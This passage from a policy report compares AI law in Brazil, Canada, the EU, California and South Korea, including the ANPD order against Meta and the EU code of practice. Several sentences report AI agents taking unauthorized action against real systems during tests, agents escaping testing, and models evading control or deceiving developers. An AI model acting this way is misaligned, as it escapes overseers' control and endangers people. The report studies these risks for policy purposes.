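| Who checks? | Undecided: the company, a third party or a public body | The eSafety Commissioner, largely from company documents |
| What follows if they fail? | Undecided | Formal warnings and civil penalties |

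The standard contains a safety-relevant requirement for two kinds of harm. The guardrails described much wider duties, but the government dropped them before the department had answered the last two questions.

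## Brazil's unfinished AI bill and the agencies that acted first

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. Much of the bill resembles the EU's AI Act, which was published five months earlier. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has not voted on the bill since. In the meantime, the data protection authority, the council that oversees the courts and the electoral court have all made binding decisions about AI, using powers they already had.

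### How the Senate reached a deal

The Senate rapporteur's opinion on Bill 2338, published by the Senado Federal (2024), lists earlier AI proposals from 2019, 2020 and 2021, most of them short texts on principles or national policy. The Senate wanted something more detailed and appointed a commission of jurists, whose report of December 2022 surveyed AI regulation in OECD countries. The jurists could therefore learn from other countries, but only from proposals, since the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the commission's draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

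Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments to the bill, according to Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-leaning news site. The main dispute was over clauses requiring AI systems to respect "information integrity" and combat disinformation, which conservative senators saw as a route to censorship. To get the bill through committee, the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages, Brasil de Fato reported, and the final list of high-risk uses left out the algorithms that recommend posts on social media. Gomes belonged to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, yet on the last day the party still asked for a separate vote on one amendment, according to the Senado Federal record. The Senate then passed the bill by a symbolic vote, in which party leaders agree and individual votes are not recorded.

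Critics on the other side thought the government had conceded too much. An opinion piece in Brasil de Fato argued that wider exceptions would leave few high-risk systems subject to duties and make it hard to add new systems to the list.

### The bill beside the EU text

| Subject | Bill 2338 as the Senate passed it | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Include social scoring by public bodies and predicting crime from personality; also autonomous weapons and systems that enable child sexual abuse material | Include social scoring and predicting crime from personality; military systems fall outside the Act |
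| High-risk uses | Include hiring, education, health care, courts and self-driving vehicles; operators must test systems and assess their impact | A similar list; providers must manage risks and show compliance before sale |
| General-purpose models | A preliminary risk assessment; for models with "systemic risk", documented tests and mitigation before release | Documentation; for models with systemic risk, evaluation, adversarial testing and mitigation |
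| Serious incidents | Report to the authority, within a period that regulators set | Report to national authorities, or to the EU's AI Office for models with systemic risk |
| Copyright | Owners can refuse the use of their works and seek payment | Providers need a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| Highest fine | R$50 million per violation, roughly €8 million | €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3 percent for breaches by model providers |

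The phrase "systemic risk" is strong evidence that Brazil's Senate borrowed from the EU, which had already settled its text when the Senate adopted the term. But the Senate left out the computing threshold that the EU uses to apply it, so Brazilian regulators would have to decide which models qualify. Until they did, a developer could argue that its model did not qualify.

The tests also cover somewhat different harms. The Brazilian text refers to foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information, whereas the EU includes public health and public security among its systemic risks. A Brazilian regulator could still treat help with making a nerve agent as a threat to the fundamental right to life, but the developer could dispute this more easily than under the EU test.

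Brazil's most substantial addition, the right of authors and publishers to be paid, has also attracted some of the heaviest lobbying. In August 2026 an advisory council of Congress held a debate on paying journalists and other producers whose material AI tools use (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). Government representatives and experts there wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026).

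The bill's R$50 million cap on fines weakens it most clearly, because that amount would matter to a Brazilian start-up but hardly at all to a frontier developer. Regulators could also impose a stronger sanction by suspending a system's development, supply or operation, but a government is more reluctant to shut down a chatbot that millions of its citizens use than to fine its owner.

### Two years in the Chamber

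The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee in May 2025 and chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had steered a major tax reform, as rapporteur (Congresso em Foco). The committee's schedule, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), set a deadline of 25 November for Ribeiro's report, with a decision planned by the end of the year. Its list of proposed speakers included representatives of China, Britain, South Korea, India, the OECD and the World Bank. The committee held twelve public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights organization. No vote had taken place by the end of the year.

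The government added a second bill in December 2025. It would set up the bodies that run the proposed national system for AI governance, including a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence and a committee of experts and scientists, according to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025) from IAB, a lawyers' institute. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganize federal agencies, so a regulator created by Congress alone could be challenged in court. The second bill fixes that problem but gives deputies another text to negotiate.

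In June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro's report was unfinished and he wanted agreement with the Senate first (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). He wanted that agreement because, if the deputies amend the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can reject their changes. By mid-July congressional leaders had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

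Business critics did not regret the bill's delay. A commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill promised companies predictability but might create uncertainty instead. The EU has postponed its own obligations for high-risk AI systems, which gives Brazilian deputies another reason to hesitate.

By October the bill had 37 rival proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In June, a Chamber committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)).

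Another committee approved a separate general framework, Bill 2668/2025, in August. It would require periodic audits of high-risk systems, by independent bodies or a company's own specialists, and set prison terms of up to eight years for using unlabeled AI content in crimes such as fraud. It still had to pass three more committees, according to GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*, an O Globo article. The article reports that Brazilian officials and experts discuss loss of control over autonomous agents but focus more on disinformation, manipulated images of minors, discrimination and jobs.

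The government made Bill 2338 a priority for the end of 2026, and on 19 November it was still awaiting the Chamber's vote (Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026)). On 3 December Ribeiro was on a panel about AI law at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026)).

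Unlike AIDA, the bill will not lapse if the current legislature ends before passing it. The Chamber shelves many unfinished bills when a new legislature begins, as one will in February 2027, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate. But the special committee will end with the current legislature, so newly elected deputies might have to restart the discussion.

### The order against Meta

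Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, could act without waiting for the AI bill because it already enforces the general data protection law of 2018, which draws heavily on Europe's GDPR.

Meta planned to start training its generative AI on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users in Brazil under a privacy policy that took effect on 26 June 2024, and to start in Europe on the same date. On 14 June it paused the European plan at the request of the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, but it went ahead in Brazil.

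On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the new policy, and to stop using personal data for AI training across its products, on pain of a fine of R$50,000 a day. It gave four preliminary reasons:

- Meta lacked an adequate legal basis, because the "legitimate interest" it relied on does not cover sensitive data.
- It had not explained the change clearly.
- It had made it too hard for people to exercise their rights, including the right to object.
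- It was using the data of children and teenagers without proper safeguards.

Regulators in Europe had raised similar concerns, and the ANPD acted eighteen days after Meta's pause there. The timing makes it plausible that the ANPD learned from them, although, as with Clearview, similar laws could have led the regulators to the same objections independently.

The episode is better evidence about companies than about regulators. Meta did not extend its European pause to Brazilians until a Brazilian authority forced it to, so there was no de facto Brussels effect.

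Meta called the order a setback for innovation and withdrew some generative AI features from Brazil in July. On 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. The plan required Meta to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use, and leave out the data of under-18s until the authority reached a final decision. Meta had more to lose from a long dispute with a regulator in one of its largest markets than from the fine, which would have come to about R$18 million over a full year, too little to explain why Meta gave way.

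In January 2026 the ANPD acted on AI again, joining federal prosecutors and the national consumer protection office in recommending that X stop Grok from producing sexualized images of real people.

### Judges and campaigns

The National Council of Justice supervises the administration of Brazil's courts. Its Resolution 615, of March 2025, sets rules for how courts develop, buy and use AI, including generative tools. Its risk tiers are like those of the EU Act and the Senate's bill. For example, courts may not use systems that predict crime from a person's traits, and they must assess the impact of high-risk systems. Judges may use a language model to help with drafting, but they must review the result and remain responsible for the decision.

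The council can enforce the duties in the resolution because it can discipline judges. A company that sells a model to a court has to meet the court's conditions on matters such as confidentiality, but the council cannot tell that company what to test before it releases the model to everyone else.

The electoral court has broader reach. It both judges election disputes and writes the detailed rules for campaigns. In 2024 it banned deepfakes in campaign material, required labels on other AI-generated content and made platforms liable for failing to promptly remove certain illegal posts. A candidate who used a deepfake could lose the candidacy or the office. For the 2026 elections the court issued Resolution 23.755, which binds those who distribute synthetic campaign material. Startupi described the court's demands on companies as immediate and severe. Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo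 embate entre os Poderes* (December 2025) had predicted that AI in the campaign would set Congress against the judiciary, because deputies had left the subject without a law.

These rules draw little on the stalled bill, and they took effect in time for the vote. But a platform can comply by labeling or deleting a video, whatever tool produced it. The rules don't require the makers of image or voice models to test beforehand how easily their models imitate a candidate.

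### Did the Meta order regulate a developer?

Each body could bind only those it already governed: holders of personal data, courts, and participants in election campaigns. Schwab and colleagues likewise found across their sample that duties apply wherever an older regime already applied. In Brazil, duties to evaluate a general-purpose model and report serious incidents exist only in bills that Congress has not passed.

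The order against Meta looks like a counterexample. Meta develops general-purpose models, the order concerned training, and the company stopped. The ANPD also acted within a week of the policy taking effect, while Canada's privacy regulators published their findings on ChatGPT after OpenAI had retired the models they had examined. An enforceable order that interrupts a training plan gives a country with no frontier developer an unusual degree of control.

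However, the order controlled only one input to the model, Brazilians' personal data. Meta could have left Brazilian posts out and released a model with the same abilities, trained on other people's data. The terms for lifting the order dealt with notices, objections and children's data, and none required Meta to test what the model could do. It would also be harder to enforce such an order against a developer with no Brazilian users, although the law covers personal data collected in Brazil wherever the company is based.

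The order does show that Brazil could enforce a duty on developers if it had one. The ANPD has imposed a deadline and a daily fine on one of the largest technology companies, and obtained changes within two months. It has since become a regulatory agency, and the Senate's bill would make it coordinator of the new governance system. This is a better arrangement for checking compliance than the one in Canada's AIDA, which put its commissioner inside the industry department. The ANPD would still need staff who can evaluate AI models, which takes different skills from reviewing privacy policies.

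## European and Californian law as a substitute for domestic law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must comply with the EU's AI Act and with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's statute on frontier models. They sell much the same models in Canada, Australia and Brazil, so these laws may also protect people in countries whose own AI bills have failed. Such protection is much more likely if the laws change the models than if they change only the documents that companies send to European and Californian authorities.

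### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the method largely open. To fill this gap, independent experts drafted a code of practice over nearly a year, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, as with Canada's code, but the EU code is backed by a statute. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. If a company signs, the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* says, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the code.

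The statute seems to have affected who signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which never signed Canada's code, all signed Europe's, as did Amazon, Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either.

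The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable levels of model ability, decide which levels are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Because each company sets its own limits, two companies could get similar test results and make opposite decisions.

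### California's SB 53

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft. The statute does not prescribe any test or forbid the release of any model, so a company could comply by following an undemanding framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

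| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in view | The four listed risks, and others the company identifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that evades control |
| Before release | Full risk assessment; no release unless the company finds the risks acceptable | Summary of the assessments made under the company's own framework |
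| What the government receives | A full report on the model | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months |
| What the public sees | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
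| Highest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million |

Legislators reduced the California bill's maximum penalty from $10 million before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also decided to keep assessments of models used only inside a company confidential.

### A pre-release test, seen from Ottawa

Suppose the US developer from the earlier example has signed the EU code and is about to release its chemistry-capable chatbot in Europe and Canada. It writes a scenario in which someone with no laboratory training tries to make a nerve agent with the chatbot's help. It then runs tests, perhaps comparing how far novices get with and without the chatbot. The testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, since a weak test would make it look safer than it is. If the results exceed the company's limit, the company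 must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before releasing the chatbot.

The company then sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. The report must justify the decision to release and include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the company does not need its approval to release the model. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

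A Canadian official has no right to any of this. The company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive details. The official might read that the company tested for help with chemical weapons and found the risk acceptable, without learning what limit the company used or how close the model came to it.

SB 53 gives Californian regulators much less power than the AI Office has, but it gives outsiders a firmer right to information. The developer must publish its summary of results by the day of release, so the Canadian official can read it as soon as anyone in Sacramento can. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. That makes the summary more reliable than a press release, though the official still cannot see the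 underlying samples or order another test.

### An incident report, seen from Ottawa

Suppose a user in Ontario talks to the chatbot for weeks and then kills someone, and the developer thinks it reasonably likely that the conversations contributed. Under the EU code, a signatory must report a death to the AI Office within ten days of learning of its model's involvement. The first report gives the dates, the victim, the chain of events and what the company intends to do. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of its resolution.

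The code does not specify that the death must occur in Europe, although a developer could argue that a European law does not cover deaths in Ontario. If the company does report, officials in Brussels will know more about a Canadian killing than any Canadian regulator, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires them to keep the information confidential. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, also warns that companies can use trade secrecy claims to block or delay access to information under the Act.

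California would probably receive no report. One death is below the threshold for a catastrophe, and the incident involves neither a stolen model nor one that has escaped its developer's control. The same would be true of a shooting on the scale of Tumbler Ridge.

If a model gave expert help that materially contributed to a nerve agent attack that injured sixty people in Toronto, its developer would have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people were still in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might well be the Canadian police. Otherwise, an official in Ottawa would have to wait for the office's annual reports, which must begin by January 2027. Those reports are anonymized, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes, and California's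 public records act does not apply to the original incident reports.

### One model, different paperwork

The European and Californian laws give Canada little information, but they may still make the chatbots Canadians use safer. Schwab and colleagues review two opposing accounts of whether this happens.

Christoph, writing in 2026, argues that companies can vary AI compliance by country more easily than they could vary privacy compliance. To satisfy Europe's GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to run a weaker set elsewhere. An AI company can use the same trained model everywhere and change the documents that accompany it. It can give European customers thorough risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum at little extra cost, because it has already paid for the model. Iradukunda had reached a different conclusion in 2025, arguing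 that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself. Because customizing a model for each market is expensive, the code would become the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the code requires such changes, and the answer varies by measure.

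| Measure in the EU code | Likely effect for a user in Canada |
|---|---|
| Remove dangerous material from training data | Same protection as in Europe |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Same protection, unless the company keeps a second version |
| Filter what users ask and what the model answers | Depends on the company, which can set filters by country |
| Limit access to vetted users | Depends on the company |
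| Protect the model from theft | Same protection |
| Report to the AI Office | None |

The two measures that a company can most readily vary by country are also among the easiest to add shortly before release. X had Grok block some images only where they were illegal, and Meta paused AI training on Europeans' posts but went ahead with training on Brazilians'. A company that judged a model too risky for Europe could also withhold it there and still sell it in Canada.

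It is also hard to credit either law with safety work that companies were doing anyway. California's legislators found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frontier safety frameworks, though not all reported consistently. For those developers, the laws mainly make it harder to abandon that work. This gives Canadians some protection, because a company under commercial pressure might otherwise shorten its tests for every market at once.

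### Forecasts of a Brussels effect

In August 2022, nearly two years before the EU adopted the final AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of it would have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. They expected companies to apply EU standards abroad mainly for high-risk systems, such as medical devices and some worker-management software. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

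Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. General-purpose models, to which Siegmann and Anderljung gave less attention, are the better test so far. The duties for these models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and most of the leading Western developers promised to follow the code. For that reason, a talk on the FAR.AI website, *The EU Code of Practice*, presents the code as a step towards a global standard. But the signatures are evidence only of what companies have promised the EU.

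The forecast that other states would copy the EU AI Act has proved less accurate. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. It also found that Peru had passed two AI laws, which analysts thought lacked effective oversight. Canada's bill, AIDA, died, and Brazil's is still waiting for a vote. This is closer to the forecast in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Act would matter abroad but have only a limited Brussels effect.

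Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the theory of the Brussels effect fits AI badly. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory in which several governments face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and each watches the others and copies selectively. EU privacy law dealt with familiar harms, he argues, whereas the risks of AI are much more uncertain. Companies may also welcome some regulation because it helps customers trust their products. He finds the EU AI Act procedural and open-ended, which makes it a poor template but leaves room for revision.

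Crum judged the Act's likely influence from its design and the nature of the market, and wrote that it was too early to measure the results. His argument that a few giants probably won't dominate AI as they dominate the internet is weaker for frontier models, because a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models. His theory still describes the Canadian and Australian drafts well, since both borrowed from several places. It also fits SB 53, because the law requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards.

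Canada can benefit from the Brussels effect by doing nothing. Crum's alternative, experimentalism, is less comforting for a country without a law. In this theory, governments learn by trying rules and comparing results, so a government that has no rules contributes little.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had set out. The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules did not postpone this date.

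It is less clear how far these powers apply before a product is on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems or people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

The AI Act exempts research, so a company could argue that the Commission cannot penalize it when an agent escapes during testing. If that argument succeeds, the Act does not cover one of the dangers that most concern people outside Europe, since an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a hospital in Winnipeg as easily as one in Warsaw. If the argument fails, any improvement in containment would protect people in both cities, because companies test a model before they adapt it for different markets and cannot easily limit better containment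 to Europe.

SB 53 would cover fewer of these events than the EU code. An agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would trigger a report only if the damage passed $1 billion or the agent had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU code calls for a report within five days of any serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

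### The case for governing deployment instead

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how frontier models are built. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that foreign rules for technology companies worked best when few politicians were paying attention, because officials could agree on details quietly and companies had adapted by the time anyone objected. AI is now a leading political issue, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. A developer that finds an EU requirement too burdensome can ask Washington to intervene.

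He praises the code's safety chapter as an effective way to apply the Act, but doubts it adds enough to SB 53 to justify the effort that went into it. He also thinks such campaigns have drawbacks, because voters in a middle power see safety advocates using their country's limited influence on a global cause, and Americans come to regard AI safety as a European import.

Leicht argues that those advocates should prepare their own countries for AI they cannot control. Criminals will use it against rich populations whose governments are slow to build defenses, so governments should fund defensive technology. They should also plan for the possibility that income moves from their workers to American AI companies, which they cannot easily tax.

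The comparison of incident rules shows that the code adds more to SB 53 than Leicht acknowledges. It covers single deaths, serious hacks and large-scale manipulation, and it gives officials actual test results. But the AI Office gets most of the benefit, which supports his wider point that European law does little for a country like Canada. His prediction about enforcement is less certain. It will prove correct if the Commission moves against an American developer and Washington forces it to back down.

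Schwab and colleagues offer a different reply, arguing that duties on developers before release and duties on companies that deploy AI cannot easily replace each other, because training determines what a model can do. A deployment rule can make an Australian app block requests for weapons instructions, but it does nothing about a copy of the model that someone has stolen or downloaded. Leicht's defensive measures would help in that case, since a well-protected hospital is safer whichever model an attacker uses. That is a good reason to spend more on defense, but it doesn't justify giving up on testing.

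### A coalition of middle powers

Others accept that single countries have little leverage and conclude that they should work together. In June 2026, policy advisers and researchers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss an international report on AI safety. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes speakers who wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversaw the report, told the meeting that Canada and its allies could help set a safer course for the world.

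The meeting's rules kept the other speakers anonymous, so their influence is hard to judge. Some of their evidence supported Leicht. One adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the necessary chips. BetaKit noted that the US government had stopped the release of an Anthropic model the week before. Carney had reportedly agreed at that month's G7 summit that the United States could lead a coalition. Another speaker, however, had found employees of American developers who wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith.

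Two campaigning organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed the most ambitious version of a coalition. In their plan, as Leicht describes it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to make the United States accept limits on AI. He thinks they are honest about what it would take to control American development from abroad, but that the plan would fail because any member could gain a great deal by defecting.

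The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so Tran suggests that countries both sides trust could quietly gain influence by auditing and certifying systems for them. Her examples are South Korea, Singapore and India, which already try to keep good relations with both powers. The idea is still theoretical, and neither power has yet agreed to let a third country inspect its most capable models.

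Members would be less likely to defect from a coalition that shares information than from one that makes threats, because a member that left would lose access to the others' findings. The AI Office already holds reports that Canada, Australia and Brazil cannot see. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Canada has no regulator responsible for general-purpose models, and its AI Safety Institute is a research office, so the government would first have to decide who would sign.

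## What twenty jurisdictions require of AI developers

Like many middle powers, Canada has no regulator for general-purpose models. In the summer of 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws and policies of nineteen middle powers and the EU, and found 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Only four of the 31 bodies designed specifically for AI had enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies, and a Kenyan commissioner's office proposed in a bill that had not passed.

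### How the count works

A count of AI laws is a poor guide to what companies must do. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) counts these laws for the G20 countries, but warns that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. Schwab and colleagues instead counted individual provisions in Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the EU.

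The count included documents that either defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or contained a provision aimed at a risk specific to such models. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and loss of human control over a model always qualified as such risks. The 101 documents that met at least one criterion range from statutes to national strategies and bills.

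The researchers then sorted the 382 provisions they found into four functions: assessing risks to society, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who must act, how strongly the duty is worded, and whether the document is legally binding. If a completed search found no provision for a function, they recorded a confirmed absence, to distinguish a jurisdiction with no rule from one that nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

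The team generally made one record for each section of a document, so a government that spreads one duty over five sections scores higher than one that puts it in a single section. The totals are therefore a poor measure of strictness.

### Common subjects, few binding duties

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four functions, and eleven address all four. These figures overstate what several countries have enacted themselves. France and Germany are among the eleven only because EU law applies there, and Chile is among the sixteen because of one bill it has not passed.

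Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions have none, counting the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions apply in a Dubai financial free zone. Britain has 44 provisions in total, but its 12 binding ones come from two statutes on online safety and crime, and none of the 12 puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

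Fifteen of the twenty binding documents never define general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. It is one for any rule meant to make developers test their models, because a company has to know whether the rule covers it. It matters less for a rule against a particular harm. For example, Canada's privacy statute does not mention AI models, but the regulators still applied it to OpenAI.

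| Function | Binding law | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Ten provisions: five Korean, three Brazilian, one Australian, one from the EU | Fewer than a quarter of all provisions require anyone to send the assessment to an authority |
| Evaluation | Six of 136 provisions | Most documents name a type of test but not the result that would count as failure |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | About half of the 90 bans on uses of AI; about a fifth of the 24 bans on abilities | 56 percent of all prohibitions do not say who should detect a breach |
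| Incident reporting | Three provisions bind AI providers, all from the EU | Only three of 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

The paper is inconsistent about which jurisdictions impose a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Its abstract says none outside the EU do, but its evaluation section counts two such duties, in the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's act. Either way, at least eighteen of the twenty jurisdictions have no such duty of their own in binding law.

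The testing requirements are also limited. In 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions, companies or agencies may assess themselves. Only the EU's code of practice and a British government paper on how its institute evaluates models mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This test would best show whether a chatbot helps a novice make a nerve agent. The study found only one prohibition on AI help with such weapons and none on offensive hacking abilities, although ordinary criminal law forbids much of what a person would do with either.

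### Canada's row

Schwab and colleagues recorded Canadian provisions on risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions, and the strongest instrument for each covers AI in general rather than one sector. They confirmed that Canada has no provisions on incident reporting. Canada's binding provisions almost certainly concern prohibitions or monitoring, because the study found binding duties to assess risks or evaluate systems only in the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia. Canada's only definition, in a non-binding document, describes generative AI by what it produces and does not mention the range of tasks a model can do.

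The most important gap is in incident reporting. A developer that learned its model had contributed to a death in Canada would have no AI-specific duty to tell the government. Schwab and colleagues single out Canada and the Emirates as having an institution that could receive such reports but no requirement to send them. Canada's institution is its AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed to refer to measurement and evaluation. A Canadian expert told the researchers that the National Research Council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. The expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority was commercialization. The government's strategy, "AI for All", supports that reading, since it treats adoption as the source of AI's benefits.

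Canada's row omits much of what has happened there. The 2023 voluntary code is missing because the study counted such codes only if following them helps show compliance with a binding law already in force. The row also omits the Clearview judgments and the privacy findings against OpenAI, which led the company to make changes.

The law firm BLG (2026) would probably say that the row misses the point. It argues that Canadian businesses face more intervention than the lack of a single AI act suggests, because Ottawa has spread expectations across several areas of law: "The compliance burden has not been deferred: it has been distributed." That is fair for banks and employers that use AI, which must deal with privacy, human rights and consumer law. But neither spreading expectations across laws nor coordinating regulators can create a duty that no statute contains, such as testing a model for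 dangerous abilities.

### South Korea's binding act

South Korea's parliament passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Apart from the EU's, it is the only AI law in the sample that binds providers across the whole economy. It regulates AI in sensitive uses, very powerful models, and generative AI, and it requires companies to disclose when output is AI-generated.

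The second of these matters most for serious harm. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the rules for "high-performance" AI start at 10^26 training operations. Companies whose systems reach that threshold may have to adopt a risk management plan and user protection measures that cover the system's whole life. Schwab and colleagues explain that the rules apply only if the model is also state of the art and meets a test of how severe its effects could be.

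If the developer of the chemistry-capable chatbot trained it with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume that the model carries systemic risk and require the developer to evaluate it. In South Korea, the model would fall outside the high-performance class, regardless of what it could explain about nerve agents. A model trained with 10^26 operations might qualify, but the Korean act does not specifically require developers to assess risks from chemical weapons or any other catastrophic risk.

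The Korean act covers AI systems that affect the Korean market, even if their developers are abroad, and it requires major foreign companies to appoint an agent in the country (Haggard and McKinney 2026, *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*). The ministry can serve orders on that agent. Canada's privacy regulators had no local agent to serve when they dealt with OpenAI and Clearview.

The penalties under South Korea's act are weak. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* puts the highest fine at 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. Brazil's data protection authority threatened to fine Meta about that much every two or three days. For at least a year, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, will generally not investigate or fine companies except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according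 to the US International Trade Administration. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* adds that officials may extend this period.

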